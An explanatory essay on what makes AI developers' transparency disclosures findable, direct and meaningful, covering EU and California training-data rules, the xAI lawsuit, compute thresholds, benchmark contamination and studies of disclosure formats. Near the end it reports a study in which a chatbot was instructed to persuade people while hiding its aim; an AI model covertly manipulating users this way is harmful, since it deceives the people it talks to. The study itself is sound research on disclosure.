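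Independent specification helps searchers distinguish information that wasn't disclosed from information they failed to find. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to keep an indicator in the report even when they decline to answer it, and to explain why if they can. A searcher who reads "not disclosed" can then stop looking. AIAL can list the models for which it found no EU training data summary, but a failed search can't by itself rule out a summary on some obscure page. A complete public register would make it much easier to tell whether a summary exists.

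Context and methods matter mainly after a reader has found the information. Google compared Gemini with GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge after giving Gemini 32 worked examples and GPT-4 only 5. A reader who found the two scores but not this difference could easily misjudge which model was better.

The principles depend on developers following them. Hugging Face already provides a standard field for a model's emissions, but the field was empty for all 26 models that Xu and colleagues studied, even though some of the developers had published figures in technical papers. X stopped updating its online transparency centre. Because companies are free to ignore such standards, the principles would probably work best as part of a legal duty.

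### A test of reasonable effort

A developer could follow most of these principles and still disagree with its critics about how much searching it can expect readers to do. A regulator could settle that disagreement by watching people search for the information.

The regulator would choose a question that the developer's documents are supposed to answer and recruit ten people from the intended audience. It would tell them the name and version of the model but not the title of the document. They would have 15 minutes and could start anywhere and use any ordinary tool, including a chatbot. To succeed, a person would have to point to the passage that answers the question, or to a statement that the developer doesn't disclose the answer, and show that it applies to the right version. The information would count as discoverable if at least eight of the ten succeeded.

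The numbers are a matter of judgement and should vary with the audience. It would be fair to give researchers an afternoon and expect them to open technical papers, but pharmacists checking a dose have much less time. The regulator should fix the numbers in advance and choose the questions itself, or developers will improve only the pages they expect it to test.

Testing a question this way would take about two and a half hours of people's time, so a regulator could test only a few important questions for each model. The results would be harder to dispute than those of a survey asking whether readers understood a document, because it is clear whether a person has pointed to the right passage.

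The test could also have helped with BLOOM-Z. If eight of ten researchers had found the owner of the computers in the linked paper, the index team would have had to accept that its search was at fault. If only two had found it, BigScience would have had good reason to add a line to the model card. The EntreMed research would probably have passed, because an investor who looked for it could have found it, even if few did.

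When everyone fails to find the answer, the developer should have a chance to show where it was. OpenAI couldn't do this for the owner of the gardening forum because its training data summary lists no domain names.

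## Does the developer have to state the fact directly?

A reader may find the right page but see only a hint of the fact, or figures from which an expert could work it out. Suppose a patient wants to know whether Fennick, the invented developer, trained its dosing model on hospital records. Fennick could respond in several ways.

| Response | What Fennick publishes | What the patient learns |
|---|---|---|
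| Direct statement | "We trained the model on 2 million patient records from 14 hospitals," or "We used no patient records" | The answer |
| Vague statement | "Our training data may include health information" | Fennick hasn't ruled it out |
| Fact left to inference | "We removed names and hospital numbers from the training data" | Probably yes, since there were hospital numbers to remove |
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing |

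The patient learns much more from the sentence about hospital numbers than from the vague one, although neither answers her question. But she could be wrong to infer that Fennick used patient records, because the numbers might have come from published case studies. If she complained, Fennick could reply that it had never claimed to use patient records. A developer that leaves readers to infer a fact can blame them for any mistake, but it takes responsibility for the fact if it states it directly.

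### A calculation with two answers

Experts often calculate facts that a developer hasn't stated. One is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the model's most serious risks and report serious incidents.

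The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Each token requires about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Suppose a fictional developer, Fennick, announces a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A reader multiplies 6 by 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>, gets 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and concludes that the model is well over the EU's threshold.

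Fennick's announcement left out that the model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for any one token. Because only 17 billion are active at a time, the reader should have used that count, which gives 1.53 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 15% of the threshold.

Both of Fennick's figures were true, and the reader used a standard formula correctly, but her answer was more than 23 times too high. Fennick may not have intended this, and may have chosen the total because 400 billion sounds more impressive than 17 billion. The mistake could still matter, especially if Fennick released the model under a free licence. The reader might then accuse Fennick of withholding technical documents that the AI Act requires for such models only when they count as a systemic risk.

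Publishing the active count would fix most of the problem, but it would still be unclear whether 15 trillion tokens is the size of the dataset or the amount of text the model processed. If Fennick ran the dataset through the model twice, the computation would double. The Act also counts computing used for later training and for producing synthetic data, which the reader would have to add to the formula's result.

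Fennick could have avoided all this by writing, "We used about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train this model, which is below the EU's threshold." AI21 Labs disclosed a training figure of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2024, but Wan and colleagues report that it gave none in 2025.

The EU's training data summaries wouldn't help the reader much. Developers give the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the top one being "More than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI ticked that box for GPT-6 Astra. Fennick would tick it too, whether it used 15 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. With 17 billion active parameters, 100 trillion tokens would put the model just over the threshold.

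### Stricter questions in the 2025 index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index used to accept some very general statements. A developer could earn the point for describing a model's capabilities by clearly describing several of them, even if the description was incomplete. Wan and colleagues decided this was too lenient, because it isn't useful to learn that a language model is capable of "text generation" when all language models are.

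Since 2025 a developer has had to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for during post-training, when it adapts a general model to particular kinds of work. A pharmacist might read that Fennick optimised its model for adult doses but not for children's. She couldn't safely have inferred this from the tests Fennick advertised, because a developer can advertise a good score on a task it never trained for.

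The team also narrowed some questions and now asks for the five largest sources of each kind of data instead of every source. Developers have less to disclose, but vague answers are easier to spot, because a phrase like "a variety of websites" might pass as a description of all a model's data but is plainly not a list of five sources.

Giving developers credit for naming whoever holds a missing fact fits this approach. If a developer rents its computers and names the cloud provider that knows how much energy they use, a journalist can ask the provider. In 2023, critics writing for EleutherAI had complained that the energy question penalised smaller developers that rent computers and don't know their energy use.

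The EU has a similar rule for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their developers have until August 2027 to publish training data summaries. If they can't provide some of the information despite their best efforts, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, they have to state the gap clearly and justify it. The index rewards developers for naming whoever has the information, which helps readers who want to keep looking. The justification required by the Commission is more useful to a regulator that suspects the developer didn't look very hard.

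Either rule could reward poor record-keeping, because a developer that never measured something can honestly say it doesn't know. The index partly avoids this by requiring the developer to name another party that has the information, which the developer can't do if nobody took the measurement.

### Should developers deny things nobody suspected?

The strictest version of this approach marks developers down for silence even when they have nothing to disclose. In their EleutherAI critique, Lambert and his co-authors objected to how the index did this in 2023. They counted more than ten questions that assumed developers were storing and selling users' data, and BLOOM-Z, the downloadable research model, lost points on seven of them. The index team told them it would give points to a developer that disclosed it did neither. The critics thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for not denying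 every possible accusation when the truth was already clear to everyone.

The point about BLOOM-Z was a good one, since BigScience couldn't see how people used the model. A list of denials could also go on indefinitely. For example, BigScience could have added that it hadn't sold the model to an army or trained it on stolen medical records.

But "everyone" here mostly means people who work with machine learning. A hospital manager who had used only online chatbots might reasonably wonder where BLOOM-Z sent her patients' details. She would have had her answer if one sentence on the model card had explained that the developers receive no data from people who run the model themselves.

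Denials are most informative when readers would otherwise expect the opposite. In 2024 several companies told the index team that they hadn't used human labour to create training data. Outsiders couldn't have safely assumed this, because developers commonly pay people to write or label examples. Readers would have learned very little from silence, since a developer that did use such workers might also have kept quiet.

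It also matters whether the developer was asked. BigScience wrote its documentation before the index existed and couldn't have known what questions it would include. Companies that prepare reports for the index now receive all 100 questions first and can answer "no" in a few seconds. It is fair to give such a company no credit for a blank answer, but much less fair to mark down a research project for not answering a question it was never asked, when the answer is obvious from how the model works.

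Some questions are unsuitable even then. The 2023 index asked for a summary of government inquiries about the model, and developers that had received none got the point only if they said so. The critics pointed out that disclosing an inquiry might be illegal. Requiring every developer with no inquiries to write "none" doesn't solve this, because a blank answer would then reveal which developer was under a secrecy order. Every developer has to be free to leave such a question blank. The 2025 index no longer includes it.

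### What developers wrote for California

AB 2013, California's law on training data, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its disclosure requirement, in *Civil Code section 3111*, calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), developers have to cover 12 topics. Several are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer bought or licensed any datasets and whether the datasets include personal information.

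OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's generative systems in under 300 words. OpenAI writes that it uses "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain". Copyright covers most of what people write, usually without registration, so trillions of tokens from public sources and partners almost certainly include protected works. "May" makes this near certainty sound like a mere possibility. A company facing copyright lawsuits has an obvious reason to prefer that word, but a novelist learns almost nothing from the sentence.

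OpenAI is similarly cautious about personal information, saying that "some of our data may include" it. In the same sentence, OpenAI mentions taking steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its datasets, so a reader can infer that there was some to begin with, much as the patient could draw an inference from Fennick's hospital numbers.

On licensing, OpenAI refers to "data that we partner with third parties to access". A partnership might involve a licence, a purchase or an exchange of services, and OpenAI doesn't say which.

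A developer can state a date and still leave readers to infer what it means. In the California summary, OpenAI writes that it began collecting data in about 2018. In its EU summary for Astra, it dates the crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The dates could both be right if the earlier one refers to pages that somebody else had collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

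Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is more direct about licensing. The company writes that it uses "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", so it clearly licenses some of them. That sentence appears under the heading "Sources and Owners of Datasets", but Inflection names no owner other than itself. It also mentions "synthetic distilled data", which suggests that it trained on another model's output, but it doesn't name the model.

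More developers may write this way. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many had apparently been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish, and expected those developers to model their own summaries on the two companies'. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that a chatbot wrote Anthropic's document, judging by its style, and thinks the company and its peers aren't taking the law seriously. Style is weak evidence of authorship, and even if Johnston is right, Claude could have written a direct answer if Anthropic had given it one.

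### The lawsuit over AB 2013

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, summarises its two main claims, which are that California is unconstitutionally forcing the company to speak and forcing it to reveal trade secrets. xAI also argues that the law is too vague. According to Popular AI, the company told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

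On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. To get a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as finding only "a distinct possibility" of that. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, so xAI lost partly because its arguments were vague. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and hadn't published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

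California's defence of AB 2013 could make it harder to require developers to state facts directly later. The state's lawyers argue that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that they also argue the law serves "an important governmental interest" in informing the public. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the state, argues that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

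These arguments are compatible but in tension. The more the state stresses how little detail it wants, the less hidden information the law can reveal, and the harder it will be to fault OpenAI for writing "may". At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends. If California wins by answering that it wants only broad descriptions, the law will survive, but the summaries may stay as vague as they are now.

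### Yes, no and other

The EU's template for training data summaries makes vague answers easier to notice, because developers have to answer many questions by ticking "Yes" or "No". It also resolves the complaint about unprompted denials, since every developer gets the same questions. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI states plainly that the model isn't a modified version of an earlier one.

When asked whether it has signed commercial licensing agreements with copyright holders or their representatives, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No". It explained that it enters into broad partnerships that "may include" rights to display a partner's content or access to material that isn't public.

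In the next field, developers that answered yes list the kinds of content their licensed datasets cover. OpenAI ticked text, image, video and audio. A reader could reasonably infer that it has licensed data of all four kinds, but OpenAI never says so. A photographer who wanted to know whether the company pays for pictures would have to notice that OpenAI had filled in a field meant only for developers that answered yes.

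Some direct answers also become less direct in the explanation. OpenAI ticked "Yes" when asked whether it had trained the model on data from users of its other products, but in the accompanying text it wrote only that it "may use" those users' interactions. When asked for the latest date on which it collected data, it wrote that "some data" dated from no later than 6 August 2026. Taken literally, this means other data could be newer, though OpenAI probably didn't mean that.

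AIAL found similar wording elsewhere. For example, Anthropic said it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft said it "may use" a particular method to filter illegal content. AIAL considers such language misleading because it seems informative but leaves people unsure whether the company did anything. This seems right for a summary of a finished model. "May" is reasonable in a policy about future models, but Microsoft knows which filters it used on a model it has already trained.

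The Commission's template is partly responsible for vague disclosures. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers have to list private datasets from third parties, other than those licensed by copyright holders, only if the datasets are already publicly known. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in that field and then described data covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". That description is extremely vague but may be all the Commission required.

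The Commission allowed this partly to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that properly completed summaries wouldn't reveal valuable secrets, because the major developers all train on more or less everything publicly available, so their lists of crawled domains should be nearly identical. xAI argues the opposite about its own sources in the California case. If several developers published full lists, comparing them would show who was right, at least about crawled websites.

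Developers have become less likely to stay silent in Europe over the past year, but they often give vague information instead. The requirement to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. An exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office could begin to enforce the rules.

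By December AIAL had graded 64 of the 80 summaries on its tracker. Only six got an A or A+ for transparency. The graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got a C or C+. Two of the six top grades went to Pleias, a small French company that trains its models on openly licensed and public-domain text. Developers can therefore give much better answers on the same form, though it is easier to be direct about data that is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

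These are researchers' grades, not legal findings. AIAL thinks summaries with low grades probably don't meet the AI Act's requirements, but the AI Office hasn't publicly ruled on any of them. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the office's first requests for information went to more than 30 developers, some of which hadn't published summaries.

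### Buried facts and fine print

American law has dealt with indirect disclosure for decades, in rules that protect investors and consumers. Under the buried facts doctrine, a company can mislead shareholders even if it has disclosed every important fact. A federal appeals court explained in *Werner v. Werner* (2001) that this happens when a fact is hidden in a very long document, or when the company discloses it in pieces that a reasonable shareholder wouldn't connect.

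In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors had told minority shareholders that $42 a share was a high price, and the shareholders argued that the shares were worth much more. The Supreme Court held that true facts elsewhere in a document could sometimes cancel out a misleading statement, but not if it would take a financial analyst to spot the conflict. The Court wrote that such a document should "inform, not … challenge the reader's critical wits". The shareholders lost the case on a different point.

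Fennick would have trouble meeting this standard if it announced the 400 billion parameters on its main page and gave the active count in a table on page 212 of a technical paper. Investors who cared whether the model fell under the EU's stricter rules would have to know that the active count changed the meaning of the 400 billion figure.

The doctrine doesn't create a general duty to speak. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths, but not complete silence, under the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. The Court compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. If Fennick published nothing about the size of its model, this rule wouldn't help anyone who wanted to know it, but the announcement with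 only the total is closer to a half-truth.

The consumer standard is stricter about presentation. When an advertisement would be misleading without a disclosure, the Federal Trade Commission generally expects the disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous", which the agency defines in its endorsement guides as difficult to miss and easily understandable by ordinary consumers. If an advertisement targets a particular group, such as older people, the agency judges the disclosure from that group's point of view.

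*FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006) shows why true statements may not be enough. The defendants posted small cheques, usually for $3.50, to millions of people and businesses. According to the small print on the back, anyone who cashed a cheque agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. About 225,000 did so, and fewer than 1% of them logged on. The appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive because of the overall impression it gave, even though the small print was accurate.

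Securities law generally expects investors to read a company's documents with some care, and protects them when careful reading isn't enough. Consumer law makes more allowance for people who don't read the small print. A footnote explaining active parameters might be enough under securities law if it appeared next to the total parameter count. An ordinary customer would probably need to be told directly that the model is below the EU's threshold.

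Neither standard was designed for AI documentation, and both mainly concern companies that are selling something. They work best alongside a law that says what developers must disclose. California's SB 53 combines the two by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks "clearly and conspicuously". AB 2013 only requires developers to post the documentation on their websites. Adding the same words to AB 2013 would make the summaries easier to find, but developers could still write a vague "may" unless the state also required a definite answer wherever they know one.

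### When experts can work it out

Requiring developers to directly state every fact that someone could calculate would be excessive. If Fennick gives the number of active parameters in its model and the number of tokens the model processed during training, an engineer can estimate the training computation in seconds. She may even prefer the raw figures, because she can see how the estimate is made and change any assumption she disagrees with.

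A developer can reasonably leave a fact unstated if the published information leads the intended audience to one correct answer by a method they ordinarily use. Fennick's fuller announcement would meet this standard for engineers but not for pharmacists. The version with only the total parameters fails even for engineers, because a competent engineer could use the usual method and get the wrong answer. A chatbot could do the multiplication for either group, but it couldn't use an active parameter count that Fennick hadn't published.

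One could argue that experts can draw the conclusions and everyone else will benefit. This often works in the stock market. When analysts work out that a company is in trouble, they sell its shares, and the lower price protects later buyers who haven't read the accounts. Courts accept a version of this argument in some securities cases, where a company can defend itself by showing that traders already knew the truth.

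Foundation models have no equivalent of a share price, which reflects what experts have worked out about a company. If an engineer discovers from Fennick's test files that the model makes mistakes with weights in pounds, pharmacists won't know unless someone tells them. Journalists and independent evaluators may do this for a famous model such as GPT-6 Astra, but they are much less likely to do it for Fennick.

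A direct statement is also usually easy for the developer to make. OpenAI knows whether it has licensed any photographs, and could tell every photographer in one sentence. The main exceptions are facts the developer hasn't worked out itself or can only estimate. In those cases, it should publish the figures and explain how uncertain they are, since a confident statement could mislead people more than the raw numbers would.

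The consequences of a mistake matter too. An engineer who misjudges how much computation Fennick used for training may write an inaccurate article, which Fennick can correct. A pharmacist who misses the pattern in the model's errors may give a child a dangerous dose, so Fennick should tell her outright to convert the weight to kilograms.

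## When is a disclosure meaningful to its readers?

Whether a disclosure is meaningful depends on who is reading it and what they have to decide. Fennick, for example, states directly that it used about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its model. An official checking which models fall under the EU's stricter rules can use that figure immediately, but a pharmacist can't do anything with it.

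The pharmacist can give the dose the model recommends, convert the child's weight to kilograms first, or stop using the model for children. A disclosure helps her if it gives her a good reason to choose one of these options. The warning about pounds gives her such a reason, unlike the overall error rate.

### Did the developer use my book?

Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. For each purpose that disclosure is supposed to serve, such as protecting copyright or personal information, they work out the least a developer would have to reveal. Laws often require less than this minimum, a shortfall the researchers call the "specification gap".

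One framework divides data transparency into two levels. At the first, developers only describe the data. Level 1a covers the dataset itself, including its size, the types of sources it came from and how the developer filtered it. Level 1b covers the supply chain, including who collected the data, what licences applied and how much the workers earned. At the second level, outsiders get some access to the data. They can ask whether a particular item is in it (2a), see part of it (2b) or see all of it (2c).

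Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. The developer used 5 million books and answers truthfully at every level.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the novelist learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | "The data includes 5 million books, many of them in copyright" | Her book might be one of them |
| 1b: supply chain information | "We licensed 1 million books from three named publishers, and bought and scanned the rest" | Her book is more likely to be there if one of the three published it |
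| 2a: membership access | A yes or no for any title | The answer |
| 2b: subset access | The full text of 5,000 of the books, chosen at random | Probably nothing, since even if the developer used her book, the chance of finding it in the sample is 1 in 1,000 |
| 2c: full data access | All 5 million books | The answer, but if it is yes, everyone else can now read her book for free |

Even if the level 1 descriptions were true, complete and clearly written, they would not tell her whether her work was in the training data. Shen and colleagues also treat a membership answer as the minimum for anyone who wants to know whether a model's training data included their name and likeness. When they wrote in January 2026, none of the policies they reviewed required one. The European Commission's recommendation that developers reply to website owners who ask comes close, but it is voluntary and covers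 domains rather than books.

Which level of disclosure is most useful depends on the reader. A random sample reveals far more text than a yes-or-no answer but is much less useful to the novelist. A researcher who wants to know how well the data represents older people or Swahili speakers needs a large random sample, and could learn little by asking about one document at a time.

Even a yes or no about whether a novel is in the training data needs some explanation. The data might contain the whole novel, a chapter that a magazine printed, or a few sentences that reviewers quoted. A search for identical wording could also miss a badly scanned copy. Shen and colleagues suggest that a membership tool could accept approximate matches, but they admit it is hard to define what counts as being in a dataset. The developer could resolve much of this ambiguity by reporting how much of the book it found.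 If it found 97%, it almost certainly had a copy, whereas 1% probably came from reviews.

Developers can reasonably object that such a tool would cost money to run and that a rival could enter thousands of titles to work out what was in the data. Answering only people who can show they own the rights to a book would greatly reduce the second problem. The novelist may also find that she can't do much with the answer. If courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, knowing that hers was used won't protect her, but she would still know what had happened to her book, which is what she asked.

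### How a law loses track of its purpose

California's AB 2013 shows how the specification gap can arise. According to Shen and colleagues, one state assembly committee argued that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what data had gone into AI products. The judiciary committee hoped disclosure would also reduce bias, address hallucinations and ease problems with privacy and copyright. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers.

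As the bill's list of purposes grew, companies and lobbyists objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Legislators reduced the required "description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a clear objective for each disclosure and to accept that disclosure isn't the right tool for every objective.

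More detail about the data wouldn't always help either. A hospital might ask to see the training data because it worries that a model will treat some patients worse than others. But Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can make up for unrepresentative data by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and a model trained on representative data can still be biased. The hospital would learn more from test results for different groups of patients.

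### Had the model already seen the exam?

Developers advertise their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. These scores can also be uninformative. If some of the questions were in the training data, which researchers call train-test overlap, the model may have memorised the answers.

Suppose Fennick truthfully announces that its model answered 900 of the 1,000 questions in a public pharmacy exam correctly. A hospital would expect it to get about 90% of new questions right. But 400 of the exam questions were in the training data, along with their answers. The model got 396 of those right and 504 of the other 600, which is 84%. The hospital should expect about 16 mistakes in every 100 new questions rather than 10. The true figure might differ a little, since the 400 questions could have been easier or harder than the rest, but 84% is a much better guide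 than 90%.

Fennick could fix this by publishing the number of overlapping questions and the score without them. It would also have to explain how it looked for the overlap, because a search for identical wording would miss translated or rephrased questions.

In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies, including IBM, the top scorer, adequately measured and disclosed the overlap between training and test data. Most companies publish test scores, so readers routinely get a figure without the information they need to interpret it. The index covered the companies' 2025 models, and some companies may have done better since.

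This omission is harder to excuse than the missing answer about the novel. The developer has both the training data and the test, so it can compare them and publish the result without releasing either. A large hospital could avoid the problem by writing its own questions and keeping them private, but a pharmacist with one shop doesn't have time to do that.

Even the corrected score, 84% on a general exam, wouldn't show her whether she can rely on the model for children. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues more broadly that benchmark results usually appear as rankings, overall scores or technical papers, which parents, teachers and doctors are unlikely to consult. It proposes a short label, like the nutrition facts on food, that links to the underlying evidence.

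### What counts as material

In financial reporting, a company has to disclose all material information, meaning anything whose omission, misstatement or obscuring could reasonably influence the decisions of a report's main readers. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that AI companies should apply the same rule. Both have a stake in the subject. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which is also a client of Allison-Hope's, and their article promotes the organization's draft recommendations on what companies should disclose.

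Whether a disclosure is meaningful depends on who is reading it and why. Investors decide where to put their money, governments decide what to regulate, and civil society groups decide what to campaign about, so one report can't satisfy all of them. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report of September 2026 is a good example of a disclosure written for particular readers. It describes misuse that the company disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic writes these reports to help governments, security teams and other developers find similar threats, and concrete cases suit that purpose.

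Allison-Hope and Wallace also think benchmark scores are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. That seems too sweeping a claim about policymakers. A legislator deciding whether to restrict models that can break into computers would want to know how good they are at it, although she might need someone to explain the score.

The rule is useful because it stops a company from publishing many harmless facts while leaving out the one that would change a reader's mind. But what the company must disclose depends heavily on who the main readers are. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled a copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Investors would consider a liability of that size material, but they don't need to know about one particular novel. So a company could meet the rule for its investors without telling the novelist anything.

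Allison-Hope and Wallace add that good reporting should be comparable between companies, consistent from year to year, timely, clear and accurate. For Fennick, this would mean counting unsafe doses the same way its rivals do and the same way it did last year, and publishing the result before hospitals sign their contracts. A company sometimes has to give up consistency, for example when a test becomes too easy to be informative. Fennick could then report results on both the old and new tests for a year, so readers can see how much of any change came from switching tests.

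These qualities make a fact easier to use only if it is relevant. An accurate, clear report every January on the size of Fennick's ethics committee would not help anyone choose a dose.

### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) doubt that designing disclosures better will usually help. They surveyed research on many laws that require one party to give another a standard set of information before a decision, such as the terms of a loan or the risks of an operation. They concluded that these laws regularly fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and that the costs usually exceed the benefits even when the laws seem to succeed.

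Their main explanation is that too many steps have to go right, even though each may be achievable on its own. Lawmakers have to identify the right information and describe it precisely. Companies have to interpret the rule, collect the facts and present them honestly. Readers then have to notice the information, understand it, and work out what it means for their own choice.

A single long document can overload readers, and so can an accumulation of disclosures that are each manageable. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026) cites a 2008 estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take about 76 working days. Shortening one company's policy would barely reduce that total.

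Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure increases inequality, because it helps people who read well and have time to spare. A large hospital can ask a specialist to read an AI model's 200-page system card, while a village clinic that uses the same model probably can't.

They do allow for exceptions. People who make the same decision regularly become good at using information about it, and very simple information can work, as with the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. But they doubt that lawmakers can use such simple disclosures widely. Readers care about different things, so a single grade leaves out what many of them need. Lawmakers also tend to add an item after each new scandal, so a simple disclosure becomes long.

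Four years later, Ben-Shahar (2014) went further in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writing about the book that grew out of the article and declaring that disclosure "cannot be fixed". That claim is hard to reconcile with the exceptions in the earlier article. Two reviewers in The Regulatory Review responded differently to the book. One accused the two professors of overreaching and ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. The other agreed that disclosure mostly fails but blamed weak regulation, which lets companies offer disclosure as a substitute for treating customers fairly.

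Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections are strongest against documents for ordinary people who face an unfamiliar choice, and few AI documents are of this kind. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) finds that few attempts to explain generative AI's security and privacy are aimed at general users. Most readers of system cards are specialists, who read many of them and get better at it. The objections are therefore a bigger problem for proposals to put a nutrition label on every chatbot than for rules on what developers tell evaluators.

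### Putting the fact where people decide

Fung and colleagues agree that disclosure often fails, but they think it can succeed when it focuses on the needs of ordinary citizens and stays ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes. For this to happen, they say, new information first has to become "embedded" in users' decisions, meaning that users routinely consider it when they choose. Companies then have to notice the change and factor it into their own decisions.

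A hygiene grade in a restaurant window fits this description well, because diners see it as they choose where to eat. Fennick could similarly put its warning next to the box where pharmacists type a child's weight. It could also make the box accept only kilograms or convert pounds automatically, and then pharmacists would hardly need the warning.

This is close to what Ben-Shahar and Schneider recommend. They think people generally want advice rather than data, and are right to rely on friends, experts and other customers' ratings. "Convert the weight to kilograms first" is advice that a pharmacist can follow in a few seconds without knowing anything about the 1,000 test questions.

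Advice requires her to trust whoever gives it. Fennick has no reason to mislead her about kilograms, but it has an obvious reason not to advise her to buy a rival's model. To choose between the models, she would need either the data or an adviser who doesn't work for Fennick.

### Two experiments with AI disclosures

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a shorter document helps readers. In *Impact Assessment Card*, they designed a one-page card that sets out an AI system's purpose, data, benefits and risks in plain language, and compared it with a full impact assessment report on the same system. The 235 participants, all in the United States, included 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the population by age, sex and race.

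The participants considered two imaginary supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. Each person got the card for one system and the report for the other, and wrote an email supporting or opposing each system. Two of the researchers then rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Email rating with the report | Email rating with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card |
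|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| General public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Members of the public who used it scored higher than the experts who used the report, although this comparison is rough because the groups had slightly different tasks. The card was also more popular, especially with the public, 70% of whom preferred it.

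The result probably overstates the card's advantage. The card's designers ran the test themselves, and they gave higher scores to emails that covered a range of points about risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card set these out under clear headings, so a writer could score well by taking one point from each. The scale also measured how well people argued, not whether they reached a sensible decision. Some participants worried that such a short document left something out. Bogucka and colleagues had put a code on the card that links to the full report, which addresses this worry well for readers who have time to follow the link.

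The other experiment kept the format much the same and changed the facts disclosed. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether telling people this makes them harder to persuade. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its aim.

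Without a notice, people moved an average of 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, they moved about the same amount, 13.1 points. With both the label and the instructions, they moved only 6.3 points.

The label failed even though almost 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. At least 98% of people in every group, including those who had seen no label, already knew they were talking to an AI. The label was public, prominent, direct and easy to understand, but it gave them no new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr call this formal rather than meaningful transparency.

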